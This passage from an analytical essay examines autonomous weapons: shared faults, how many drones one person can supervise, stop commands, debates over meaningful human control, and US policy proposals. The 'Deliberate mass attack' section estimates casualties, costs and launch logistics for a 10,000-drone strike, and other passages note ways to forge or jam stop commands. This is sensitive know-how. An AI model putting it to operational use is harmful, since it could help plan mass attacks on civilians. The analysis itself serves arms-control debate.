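Shared faults are also harder to discover through experience. After 300 missions with 1,000 weapons each, a military would have seen about 300 independent faults and could have started to correct them. A shared fault would have a 74% chance of not having appeared at all. The 300,000 flights without a failure would then amount to only 300 trials, and they would be strong evidence against a shared fault only if the missions varied enough to include the conditions that trigger it.

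A commander who cares only about avoiding an accident on today's mission would prefer the shared fault, since 63% of missions with independent faults include at least one faulty weapon. But the harm from 1,000 simultaneous failures could be more than 1,000 times the harm from one. Hospitals may cope with one strike on a bus but not with hundreds in an hour, and an enemy is less likely to accept that so many attacks were a mistake.

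### Rare errors and many encounters

Independent errors also become frequent when many weapons are used. As with the Patriots, a small error rate matters more when there are many encounters, and a large fleet can have a million encounters within days. Suppose each drone has an error rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters, flies eight hours a day and passes 20 civilian trucks an hour. Each drone then has 160 encounters a day.

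| Drones in use | Encounters a day | Wrong attacks, on average | Time to reach a million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | One every two months | 17 years |
| 50 | 8,000 | Four every five days | Four months |
| 1,000 | 160,000 | 16 a day | Six days |

The software has the same error rate in every row, so a test report that gives only that rate would look the same for one drone as for 1,000. But a commander who could accept one wrong attack every two months might not accept 16 a day. Any comparison with soldiers should use the same number of encounters for both, since soldiers might also make many mistakes if they inspected 160,000 trucks a day.

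An average error rate may also hide a common-mode fault, meaning one that all the weapons share. Suppose the drones' software always mistakes one unusual model of fire engine for a missile launcher, and that model makes up one in 10,000 vehicles in the test area. The test would give an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but in a town whose fire brigade owns 12 of these vehicles, the drones could attack all 12 in an afternoon.

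### How many weapons one person can supervise

In the first example, each of the 50 drones had its own operator or supervisor, but militaries want large numbers of drones partly so that they need fewer people. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, reports that American military drones have normally needed at least one operator each. It contrasts this with CODE, a DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation.

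Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively "fan-out", and calculate it as follows:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect tolerance) / interaction effort

Interaction effort is roughly the time a person must spend on a robot each time it needs attention. Neglect tolerance is how long the robot then works acceptably by itself.

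Suppose each drone finds a possible target every 10 minutes and the operator needs 30 seconds to study the picture and decide. The operator can leave the drone alone for the other 570 seconds, so fan-out is 600 / 30, or 20 drones. An operator with 50 drones would have 12 seconds per decision, not much more than the 7 or 10 seconds the West Point cadets had to identify an aircraft.

Even 20 is optimistic, because it assumes that requests arrive evenly and the operator never pauses between decisions. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. If this adds 10 seconds to every decision, fan-out falls to 15.

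Thinking time is hard to measure directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure fan-out and how long the robots stay active, then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort.

The formula has a more serious weakness for weapons. Neglect tolerance ends when a robot's performance becomes unacceptable, but a robot may appear to be doing well when it is not. Olsen and Goodrich describe one that quickly gets closer to its goal while driving into a dead end. Similarly, a drone with a targeting fault could find and destroy the wrong targets on schedule, and by the usual measures it would need no attention. So even when fan-out is high, a person who can keep many drones busy may not notice which ones are attacking civilians.

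### One commander and a hundred robots

The OFFSET trials used much larger numbers of vehicles. Adams and Hamell's team had two commanders, who usually worked separate shifts. On the main data-collection days, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones on the same display. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders to groups, for example to survey a building, and the software usually chose which vehicles to send.

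The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements that included heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. The estimate exceeded their overload threshold 377 times out of 12,181, or about 3%. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots on a realistic mission.

This is good evidence that a skilled person can direct such a swarm, but weaker evidence about workload. Both commanders had been on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft.

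The trials also did not test whether the commanders could catch wrong attacks. Printed markers stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots' software recognised a marker by looking up its number. The commanders did not have to decide from a blurred picture whether a person was carrying a rifle or a shovel.

The commanders' difficulties are better evidence of how well they could have stopped a failure. They found selecting individual vehicles slow and error-prone, and one said that doing so kept them from paying attention to larger tasks. This commander once had to launch only the simulated drones from a staging area that also contained real ones, knowing that a wrong choice could endanger the safety crew. Someone who had to find the three faulty drones in a swarm of 100 would face the same problem with less time.

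At another point, communication problems left the displayed positions at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," the commander said. If 50 armed drones were each making a wrong attack every 10 seconds, a half-minute delay could allow 150 more wrong attacks before the supervisor saw what was happening.

A swarm under one commander can also involve many other people. The Northrop Grumman team brought 274 vehicles and had a single operator, but a separate commander made the decisions. An engineer monitored the condition of the swarm, a field officer managed operations, and eight or nine others handled logistics, deployment and safety. The team had about one person for every 20 vehicles, but most of these people were not in a position to notice a targeting error.

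Newer work suggests that sudden changes in the number of drones affect operators, as the total number does. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the participant had to report its colour. When the next clip had two more or two fewer drones, accuracy hardly changed. When it had eight more, people did worse than when the number stayed the same, and some described large increases as stressful or disorienting.

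The experiment was small and used members of the public, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring in practice. They also say that the number of robots a person can manage depends on the task, the display and how the robots behave. Still, a common-mode failure would be far more abrupt than any change in the experiment, because the number of drones needing attention would jump from none to all of them.

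### Stopping drones one at a time or all together

A supervisor who must stop 50 drones one by one, at 10 seconds each, needs 500 seconds, which is more than eight minutes. The fiftieth drone keeps attacking while the supervisor stops the other 49. The next table compares this with a group stop, a single command that halts every drone after 10 seconds. In both hypothetical cases, all 50 drones make their first wrong attack at the same moment and the supervisor reacts at once.

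| Time between each drone's wrong attacks | Total with a group stop | Total if stopped one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| 1 minute | 50 | 239 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 379 |

The queue causes no additional wrong attacks if the drones attack slowly, because the supervisor reaches the last one before it attacks again. At one attack every 10 seconds, stopping the drones one at a time prevents only 21 of the 400 possible wrong attacks. If the military had enough people, using five supervisors with 10 drones each would reduce the total in the middle row from 239 to 75.

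A group stop is much faster, but it is a single point of failure. Suppose it fails one time in 100 and the supervisor has no other way to stop the drones. With one attack a minute, there are 50 wrong attacks when the command works and 400 when it doesn't. The average is 53.5, still far fewer than if the supervisor stopped the drones one by one. But a targeting fault might also disable the command, as it might for a single drone. The supervisor should therefore have a separate channel for stopping individual drones, and each drone still needs its own timer.

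An enemy who learned to forge the group stop command could also disable all 50 drones, and if the drones were defending a base, it would be open to attack. For the same reason, a supervisor may be more hesitant to halt every drone over one suspicious attack than to halt a single drone. Dividing the swarm into groups of 10, each with its own stop command, would make that decision easier and limit a single forged command to 10 drones. But if all 50 drones had the same fault, the supervisor would need to send five commands instead of one.

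### Deliberate mass attack

If a commander orders 10,000 working drones to kill civilians, that is misuse, and the deaths do not count towards aggregate damage potential. Even excellent software and a reliable group stop would not protect anybody from a commander who wanted the attack to continue.

Autonomy removes a limit on how many weapons an attacker can use at once. If every drone needs a pilot, the attacker needs 10,000 pilots to fly 10,000 drones simultaneously. If one person can supervise 20 drones, the attacker needs 500 supervisors. If the drones need no supervision, the attacker needs only enough people to prepare and launch them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Anthony Aguirre have warned that small autonomous drones could therefore become weapons of mass destruction. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, has argued that large armed swarms should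 count as such weapons.

A government that wanted to massacre civilians with piloted drones would have to rely on thousands of pilots who could see their victims on a screen, and some of them could refuse. That possibility is a real obstacle but not a dependable one, because soldiers have often carried out such orders.

Scharre disputes the more dramatic versions of this warning. He doubts that governments would mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians, that such drones would be impossible to defend against, or that terrorists could launch coordinated attacks on that scale. The disagreement is largely about practical limits, and rough arithmetic shows which are most likely to hold.

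Payload limits each drone but not necessarily the whole attack. If 10,000 drones each carried half a kilogram of explosive, they would carry five tonnes in total, less than a third of the 40,000 pounds (18 tonnes) that Scharre's intercontinental bomber can deliver with a small crew. But most of a bomb's energy goes into buildings and empty ground, whereas a drone that flies up to a person before exploding needs very little explosive to kill them. Unlike a bomb, drones could also be set to attack only people of a certain age, sex or appearance.

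Cost is probably a weak obstacle for a state. The small drones that Adams and colleagues list cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, so 10,000 would cost from $7.5 million to $39 million, not including explosives and targeting software. Russia and Ukraine have deployed millions of drones. A terrorist group might also find the money, but it would have more trouble buying 10,000 drones without attracting attention.

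Defences could greatly reduce the number of deaths. Suppose 10,000 drones attack, and half of those that get past the defences kill one person each. If defenders stop 50% of the drones, 2,500 people die, compared with 500 if they stop 90% and 50 if they stop 99%. Jamming would be less useful against drones that need no radio link, so defenders would have to rely more on guns, interceptors and physical barriers such as nets. An army may have these around a base, but a city is much harder to cover, and people can't stay indoors indefinitely.

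The OFFSET trials provide some evidence for one limit, logistics. On the day important visitors came to watch, Adams and colleagues' team laid out 91 vehicles and planned to launch them all immediately. In the first 35 minutes, 74 set off. At that rate, launching 10,000 vehicles in the same time would take about 135 such teams. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so even at 50 kilometres an hour they could have flown less than 17 kilometres. An attacker with similar drones would have to bring them close to the target without being noticed.

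The comparison overstates the difficulty in some ways. The OFFSET teams were testing prototypes in 2021 and had to protect bystanders, recover their drones and change the batteries. Single-use drones need none of that after launch, and an attacker could pack them into containers that open automatically. Trucks could carry them close to the target, as in Operation Spiderweb. But that operation was a state's attack on aircraft, which is very different from an attack on thousands of people.

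A large attack by a state with time to prepare is therefore more plausible than one by a small terrorist group, and civilians with no air defences would be in the most danger. States can already kill large numbers of civilians with bombs and artillery. Autonomous drones would let them do so more cheaply and more selectively, with fewer willing participants. A smaller attack would be easier for terrorists to organise, and even 100 drones could kill dozens of people in a crowd.

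## What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners and diplomats who call for "meaningful human control" over weapons want a person to understand an attack well enough to judge whether it is lawful, and to answer for it afterwards. This is more than control in the ordinary sense, which a commander has even when ordering a drone to kill civilians. They disagree about whether the person must also be able to stop the weapon after launching it, which directly affects the weapon's damage potential.

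### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" appeared as early as 2001–02, in an article on robotic warfare by T. K. Adams that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit the first use to a 2013 paper on UK policy by the British campaign group Article 36. Article 36 did bring the phrase into the debate, with a series of papers urging states to make such control over individual attacks a legal requirement.

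The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it was vague. Governments that were unwilling to discuss a ban could discuss control without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins. By May 2014 the phrase was a major theme of the UN talks. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it could become a platitude that only appeared to solve the problem.

Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a deliberate action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the result. It also said that control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration. It did not ask for a way to call the attack off. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group critical of autonomous weapons, went further and asked that commanders have full awareness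 of the target area, time to deliberate, and "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack."

### Four accounts of control

Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on sensors and computers for information about the target, but weighs that information against everything else the pilot knows about the situation. They contrast the pilot with a person in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on, without knowing anything about the attack.

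They derive three components of meaningful control from such cases. First, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the military must have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that being able to stop a weapon after launch can help people control it but is not necessary. They point out that nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. If control required that ability, people would hardly ever have controlled their weapons, and the definition would reveal little about autonomy. Someone who understands how a missile behaves and uses it only where it will work can control it even if nobody can recall it.

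This precedent is weaker for weapons that search for targets. Little can change in the seconds before a stone lands, but a loitering munition may fly for hours. Horowitz and Scharre themselves say that a definition has to capture what is new about autonomy, and that includes the long gap between the human decision and the attack.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two more abstract conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a school bus stops beside a target and those people would have reason to hold fire, the system has to hold fire. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and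 to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, a stop command is useful for control, but the definition does not require one. The "system" includes people as well as machines, so tracking can succeed because the software holds fire or because an operator intervenes. A stop command is also not enough by itself. The Patriot operator who switched his battery to "ready" in 2003 was at the controls, but he did not understand that it would fire at once. In practice, tracking may still require a way for people to intervene when a weapon is over a town, since otherwise the software would have to recognise every kind of reason a person might have for holding fire.

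In a 2019 paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini think any single formula for all weapons will be too lax or too strict. They want human control to provide a fail-safe, make it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and property. They adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale of human control and say when each level would be acceptable.

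| Level | Division of work | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | For targets that planners have already chosen, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | For purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down rockets |
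| L5 | A program selects and attacks with nobody further involved | Only if limits on time and area are so tight that the targeting decision is really a person's |

States would have to agree beforehand on the exceptions at L3 and L4. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would be a reason to return to the two highest levels of human control.

Here the need for a stop command depends on who chose the target. If a person chose a particular line of tanks, the missiles fired at it count as L1 even if nobody can recall them. If a weapon chooses its own targets, a person must be able to veto its attacks when it is purely defensive and must approve each attack in advance when it is offensive.

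Defensive systems may have to fire faster than a person can react, so the supervisor may not have time to use the veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly acknowledge this weakness in the exception for such systems. The exception is reasonable mostly because the targets are rockets and shells with nobody inside. It would be harder to justify for a Patriot battery, which can also shoot down crewed aircraft.

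*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, divides control into three kinds of measure. A military can limit the weapon itself, for example its targets and operating time. It can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out of the area. It can also have people supervise the weapon and intervene. Stronger measures of one kind can partly make up for weaker measures of another, so if a ship's defences act too fast for people to supervise, they need tighter limits on what they may attack.

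They consider the ability to intervene necessary wherever there is a clear risk that circumstances will change after activation, which they think is nearly everywhere. They allow exceptions for narrow uses against objects, if other measures make it sufficiently certain that civilians are safe. Weapons that target people would probably always need supervision, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and attacking that soldier would then be unlawful.

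Boulanin and colleagues base this partly on existing law. People who plan or carry out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. In their reading, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, so this duty continues throughout the flight. But a crew that has lost all contact with its weapon gets no new information from it. The law says what operators must do with new information, but it is less clear whether they may use a weapon that prevents them from getting or acting on it.

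### Control before launch and control after it

Some experts believe that people can exercise all the necessary control in advance by choosing the target, the place and the time, and that the weapon then carries out their decision. The Dutch government has supported a version of this view, in which commanders control a weapon mainly by planning its mission. Boulanin and colleagues accept this reasoning for some targets. An incoming missile or a warship will still be a military target in an hour, whereas a bridge an army is using may no longer be one.

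Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that planning works for targets whose position people already know, but not for targets that a weapon finds during its search. A state has a duty to take care to spare civilians throughout an attack, and it cannot fulfil that duty if its agents can no longer influence the attack.

The HARM and the Harpy make a good comparison because both attack radars and users can't reliably stop either one after launch. Suppose that each hour there is a 2% chance of a change near a radar that would make attacking it wrong, such as a field hospital moving in beside it. The chance of such a change is about 0.15% during the HARM's flight of four and a half minutes and about 4.9% during two and a half hours of a Harpy's flight. If operators could recall the Harpy and learned of half of these changes in time, the risk of a wrong attack would fall to about 2.5%, still far higher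 than for the HARM.

A short flight can therefore protect people better than a recall command on a long one, which supports control in advance as long as the time is short. But this protection depends on how old the information is, including the time that passed before launch. If the intelligence about the radar is already an hour old at launch, the figures rise to about 2.1% for the HARM and 6.8% for the Harpy, and most of the HARM's advantage disappears.

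These figures also leave out mistakes that planners made at the start. The F-15E crew that spared the church in Kosovo was apparently correcting such a mistake, not responding to a change during the flight. Planning mistakes are as good a reason for giving people a chance to intervene as the changing circumstances that supporters usually stress, and they apply to short flights as well.

By Horowitz and Scharre's criteria, a HARM fired at a known radar is under meaningful control. A Harpy could be too, if its operator knows enough about the search area to judge that any radar there would be a lawful target. This might be true of a stretch of sea with only enemy warships in it, but it would be hard to establish for land with airports and weather stations.

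Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept the Harpy on those terms. They cite a later model, the Harpy NG, as a weapon that can loiter while conditions on the ground change. Under Boulanin and colleagues' standards, the Harpy might qualify for the narrow exception for attacks on objects, but only if civilians were kept away from every radar within its reach. Radars also have crews, and Boulanin and colleagues note that ethical concerns about attacking people can extend to those inside or near a targeted object.

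The HARM may not always be under meaningful human control. Scharre and Horowitz do not count it as autonomous, partly because a pilot would waste it by firing without a known or likely radar ahead. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject almost the same argument for the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for vehicles inside a box marked on a map, though they call the missile a borderline case. They reason that even if the user is convinced the box contains valid targets, the missile still selects which vehicle to hit. By that reasoning, a HARM is under control when the pilot has located the radar, but this is doubtful when a radar is only probably somewhere ahead.

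An early version of the British Brimstone missile had to find its own targets. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person choose the target with a laser.

### Deveraux's argument for control in advance

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, makes the fullest recent case for concentrating on decisions made before launch. Deveraux argues that American policy should not fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop, and the usual labels for human involvement describe only the last moments before a strike.

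Deveraux also objects that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times but does not spell out what a commander must do before using such a weapon. He would fill this gap with requirements in four areas. Certified operators would help plan each mission. Policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. Commanders would limit the targets, the area and how long a weapon could operate without human contact. The military would investigate attacks that went wrong. Under his proposal, a commander who met these requirements would have exercised appropriate judgement, even if nobody could reach the weapon afterwards.

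His best evidence comes from defensive systems. Their supervisors often have too little time to intervene, or trust the machine, so people exercise most of their control through how they set the system up. The experiments on automation bias support him. He also points to the Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American sea mine from the Cold War that held a torpedo. It listened for submarines and ignored surface ships, and once it was on the seabed, no person chose what it attacked.

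The strongest reply to Deveraux is that he wants to define the "loop" so broadly that no weapon could ever be outside human control. Even a weapon released over a crowded city to attack anything that moves would count as under control, because somebody designed and launched it. A standard that every weapon meets cannot help a commander decide which ones to refuse. His four sets of requirements could, so this objection does not defeat his practical proposal, but the proposal has to be based on those requirements and not on the claim that people are always in control.

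The more serious problem is that a plan can include only what people know when they make it. Boulanin and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control at the point of use. One of Deveraux's own examples shows why. He imagines loitering munitions over a road that the enemy must use for supplies, with permission to attack any group of three or more vehicles. The commander may be right at launch that only enemy convoys use the road, but if an aid convoy or several families in cars take it an hour later, they also match the description.

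Certified operators and a properly authorised order would not prevent that attack, and an investigation would come after it. Deveraux accepts that such strikes could happen without anyone being aware of them. Nobody would then begin to correct the failure, and the munitions could keep attacking until all of them had been used.

Human supervisors are weak safeguards, so a military should not rely on a stop command alone, but their weakness does not show that it can do without one. In 2003 a Patriot operator failed to prevent the loss of a Tornado jet, but commanders could still change how the other Patriots operated.

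Mines are also an awkward precedent for control in advance. Nobody can supervise a landmine, so armies relied on fences, warning signs and similar measures to keep people away. Boulanin and colleagues note that these did not protect civilians effectively. The Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The CAPTOR mine is a more favourable case because it hunted submarines, very few of which are civilian. These examples suggest that control in advance can work where there is almost nothing civilian to hit, and is much less dependable elsewhere.

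Deveraux treats a stop command as helpful but not necessary. In his examples, operators supervise where they can, and he counts it as an advantage of an airborne minefield that a commander could switch it off to let neutral traffic through. He disagrees with Boulanin and colleagues mainly about what to do when communications are poor. He describes the American rule that a weapon must return or destroy itself if it cannot finish within its limits or get new instructions as an extra burden on units in such places. Boulanin and colleagues would treat likely jamming as a reason to restrict the weapon more tightly.

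### What damage potential adds

One reason Horowitz and Scharre give for wanting meaningful control is the worry that a failing autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. But neither their three components nor Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels measure that danger. For example, a Harpy with one warhead and a drone with eight missiles are both at L5 if they search for hours without supervision.

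Damage potential separates these weapons and provides a reason to demand more control as the possible harm increases. Suppose a military decides that no single weapon may make more than N wrong attacks after a failure. The weapon can meet this limit in two ways. Either it carries no more than N munitions, or a supervisor can stop it in time:

M ≤ N or t < N / r

As before, M is the magazine depth, r is the rate of wrong attacks and t is the correction time.

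If each wrong attack would kill two people and the military will accept at most four deaths, N is 2. If the eight-missile drone makes one wrong attack every 10 minutes, a supervisor would have to be able to stop it in less than 20 minutes. At one wrong attack a minute, the supervisor would have less than two minutes. A version with two missiles would stay within the limit even without a stop command.

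This explains why both sides can find convincing examples. People who cite a single missile that nobody can recall have chosen a weapon that does limited damage because it can strike only once. Their opponents tend to imagine weapons that search for hours and can attack repeatedly, and those do need somebody to stop them.

The calculation also reveals when human control is only nominal, because it does not count rubber-stamping a machine's choices as control. Boulanin and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon operated this way may be "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

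Accepting four deaths but not six is a moral and political choice that cannot be derived from the formula. It may reasonably differ between a weapon that saves a ship's crew and one that destroys trucks. The limit also has to apply to the combined total for all weapons that share the same fault. Fifty drones with two missiles each would individually meet a limit of two wrong attacks, but together they could make 100.

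### Responsibility and dignity

A weapon's damage potential cannot determine who should answer for a wrong attack, and responsibility can be hard to assign whether the weapon kills one person or sixteen. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how the commander, the supervisors, the manufacturer, the programmers and the reviewers who approved the weapon could each say that they played a limited part and could not have predicted what it would do. Criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and it might be impossible to prove any of these against anyone. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootdowns as a real example of this problem.

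An estimate of damage potential could still be useful evidence. A commander who saw an estimate that a drone could make eight wrong attacks over a town, and launched it without any means of stopping it, would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But a low estimate could also help a commander avoid blame for a death that more care would have prevented.

Dignity is even further from what the formula measures. A small drone could carry one charge, just strong enough to kill one person, and software that almost never mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Its damage potential would be one death. Somebody who judges weapons by their results might well approve of it if it wrongly killed fewer people than a soldier would.

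Others object to how the weapon selects targets, even if it kills only enemy soldiers whom the law allows it to attack. Boulanin and colleagues identify two parts to this objection. The first is that the weapon treats a person as data that matches a target profile. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on executions, said that people would become "zeros and ones." The second is that nobody has the chance to show mercy. A soldier may spare an enemy who is bathing or running away, even though the law would permit the attack, whereas the weapon attacks whenever its sensors find a match.

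One objection to the dignity argument is that people killed by artillery do not get individual consideration either, since the gunners may see only coordinates. Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody at least decided to fire at that place and moment, and could have decided otherwise. This answer treats a person's decision about a specific use of force as what matters morally, so it also counts against some weapons that people control. Boulanin and colleagues accept this, saying that similar concerns might arise if people relied too heavily on data such as a mobile phone signal when deciding whether to attack someone.

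Applied strictly, the objection would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons that endanger people or their property, and might leave only those that attack uncrewed military objects, such as rockets or drones. Better software or less ammunition would not resolve it, so low damage potential cannot establish that a weapon should be allowed to kill a person without a human decision. People who believe that such a killing wrongs the victim will reject even a small drone at any failure rate, while those who care only about the results will want to know that rate.

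### Whether safety makes these weapons look acceptable

Critics could even object that measuring damage potential does harm. If a military announces that its drone can kill at most one person by mistake, the public may conclude that the drone is safe and stop asking whether a drone should choose whom to kill at all. The smallest anti-personnel weapons would get the best scores, although they raise the question of dignity most sharply.

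Amoroso and Tamburrini want weapons to explain their suggested targets to operators, but they similarly warn that nobody should take these explanations as a reason to accept autonomous targeting in general.

The concern is realistic because some supporters of autonomous weapons expect safety measures to win acceptance. Deveraux suggests that a formal database of accidents would help the military learn from them, and that the resulting culture could help "appease" critics. He thinks the Pentagon's requirement for explainable systems is probably meant to build trust within the military while the weapons become normal on the battlefield. This doesn't make either measure a bad idea, but both could reduce opposition without answering the moral objection.

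Refusing to measure the danger would also have drawbacks. Russia is already using drones that can select their own targets, and limiting their ammunition or flying time would protect people whether or not governments ever agree on a ban. Governments can reduce the risk of false reassurance by treating low damage potential as one condition among several, so that a weapon that meets it could still be unacceptable because of what it targets. Landmines offer some encouragement, since decades of fences and warning signs did not prevent a ban on them. But the signs may have made the mines seem tolerable for longer, and civilians were injured and killed in the meantime.

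## Rules that limit time, area, number and learning

The problem of weapons that nobody can call back arose with land mines, long before armed drones. International law requires some mines to disable themselves after a set period, so that they do not stay dangerous after the soldiers who laid them have left. Such a rule limits the correction time, t, in the formula for damage potential. Other rules and proposals limit the number of attacks (M), their rate (r), the number of wrong targets within reach (K) or the harm done by each attack (h), but few of them specify a figure.

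### Timers and their limits

A similar timer on a drone would start at launch, not at the first mistake. Suppose the hypothetical drone with eight missiles makes a wrong attack every 10 minutes once it starts making mistakes, and its timer disarms it two hours after launch. If it makes its first wrong attack after 95 minutes, it makes three before the timer runs out. If it makes the first after 20 minutes, it has fired all eight missiles half an hour before the timer runs out. To guarantee no more than two wrong attacks, the timer would have to run out within 20 minutes of launch, which is too short for most patrols.

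A timer that an operator can renew would protect people better. If the operator must confirm every 15 minutes that the drone may continue, and contact breaks just after a confirmation, the drone can make at most two wrong attacks before it disarms itself. However, an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming it for 15 minutes, and the timer does not help if operators keep confirming because they have not noticed the failure.

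Timers can also fail. If one in 100 does, 10 mines out of 1,000 stay active, possibly for years, whereas a drone with a broken timer stops when it runs out of fuel. A rule for mines therefore has to specify how reliable the timer must be as well as how long it may run.

### The Pentagon's directive

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 was due for an update by 3 September 2026. The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not cover the CAPTOR mine, which Deveraux uses as a precedent for control in advance.

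Under the 2023 version, designers must make sure that the people using a weapon can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its attacks. An American government paper of August 2018 explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible. The right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgement covers the wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean manual control.

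The directive is more specific about time and area. Tests must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. This limits t and K, but the commander chooses the limits and could, for example, let a drone search a city for eight hours.

A weapon can obey this rule only if it can detect that it has reached a limit. It needs only a clock to detect a time limit, but it must determine its position to detect an area limit, which may be difficult if an enemy is jamming satellite navigation. The rule does not stop a drone from attacking civilian trucks within the permitted area and time, because the drone has not reached any limit that it can detect.

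The directive's general aim is to make failures rarer and less harmful. It also requires that operators be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Read strictly, this rule would prohibit any learning in flight that affects targeting, because nobody can retest a drone between two attacks.

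Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Congress has not written the directive's limits into law, but it requires the department to report policy changes within 30 days, to report any waivers, and to describe each year until 2029 which autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These requirements make it harder to loosen the policy unnoticed, but they do not prevent the department from loosening it.

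### A five-second minimum

In a 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress pass a law guaranteeing a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

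ARI takes the five-second figure from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal understanding. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time helps less. Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the useful range, and ARI calls it necessary but not sufficient for oversight.

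But the paper also argues that when an operator has 10 seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, because nobody can take in a recommendation and override it in that time. It cites the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003, who had less than 10 seconds. If this argument is right, the paper's five-second window would often be too short to prevent the mistakes ARI is worried about. The West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft and still got many of them wrong.

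The window's effect on damage potential depends on what happens when it closes. If the weapon then fires unless somebody has objected, the rule mainly slows it down. A drone that could otherwise fire eight missiles in seven seconds would need 35 seconds if it handled one target at a time. A supervisor who could stop it after 22 seconds would then limit it to five wrong attacks instead of eight, but one who needed 55 seconds would still prevent none. For a drone that attacks every 10 minutes, the extra five seconds make practically no difference.

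The drone might also present all eight targets at once. All eight windows would then close after five seconds, leaving the operator about 0.6 seconds for each target.

If the weapon instead has to wait for approval, the window matters much more. The weapon does not fire if the operator is unsure, distracted or out of contact. ARI seems to intend this version, because it writes that the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default. A law would have to state that the weapon must wait for approval, since a minimum number of seconds is compatible with both versions.

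The exceptions are also a problem. ARI's main historical evidence is the Patriot shootdowns, but the exemption would cover a Patriot that defends troops against ballistic missiles. ARI also describes lost communications as the strongest military argument for autonomy, and as a situation in which mistakes are most dangerous because nobody can intervene. Commanders would be most likely to ask for waivers for missions where communications might be lost. The rule would still have some effect on those missions, since a commander would have to justify removing the person and Congress would learn of it.

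ARI's second proposal would require suppliers to provide a "model card" before a military buys a weapon. This standard document would list the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which the software has passed tests, its known failures, and the uses for which it is unsuitable.

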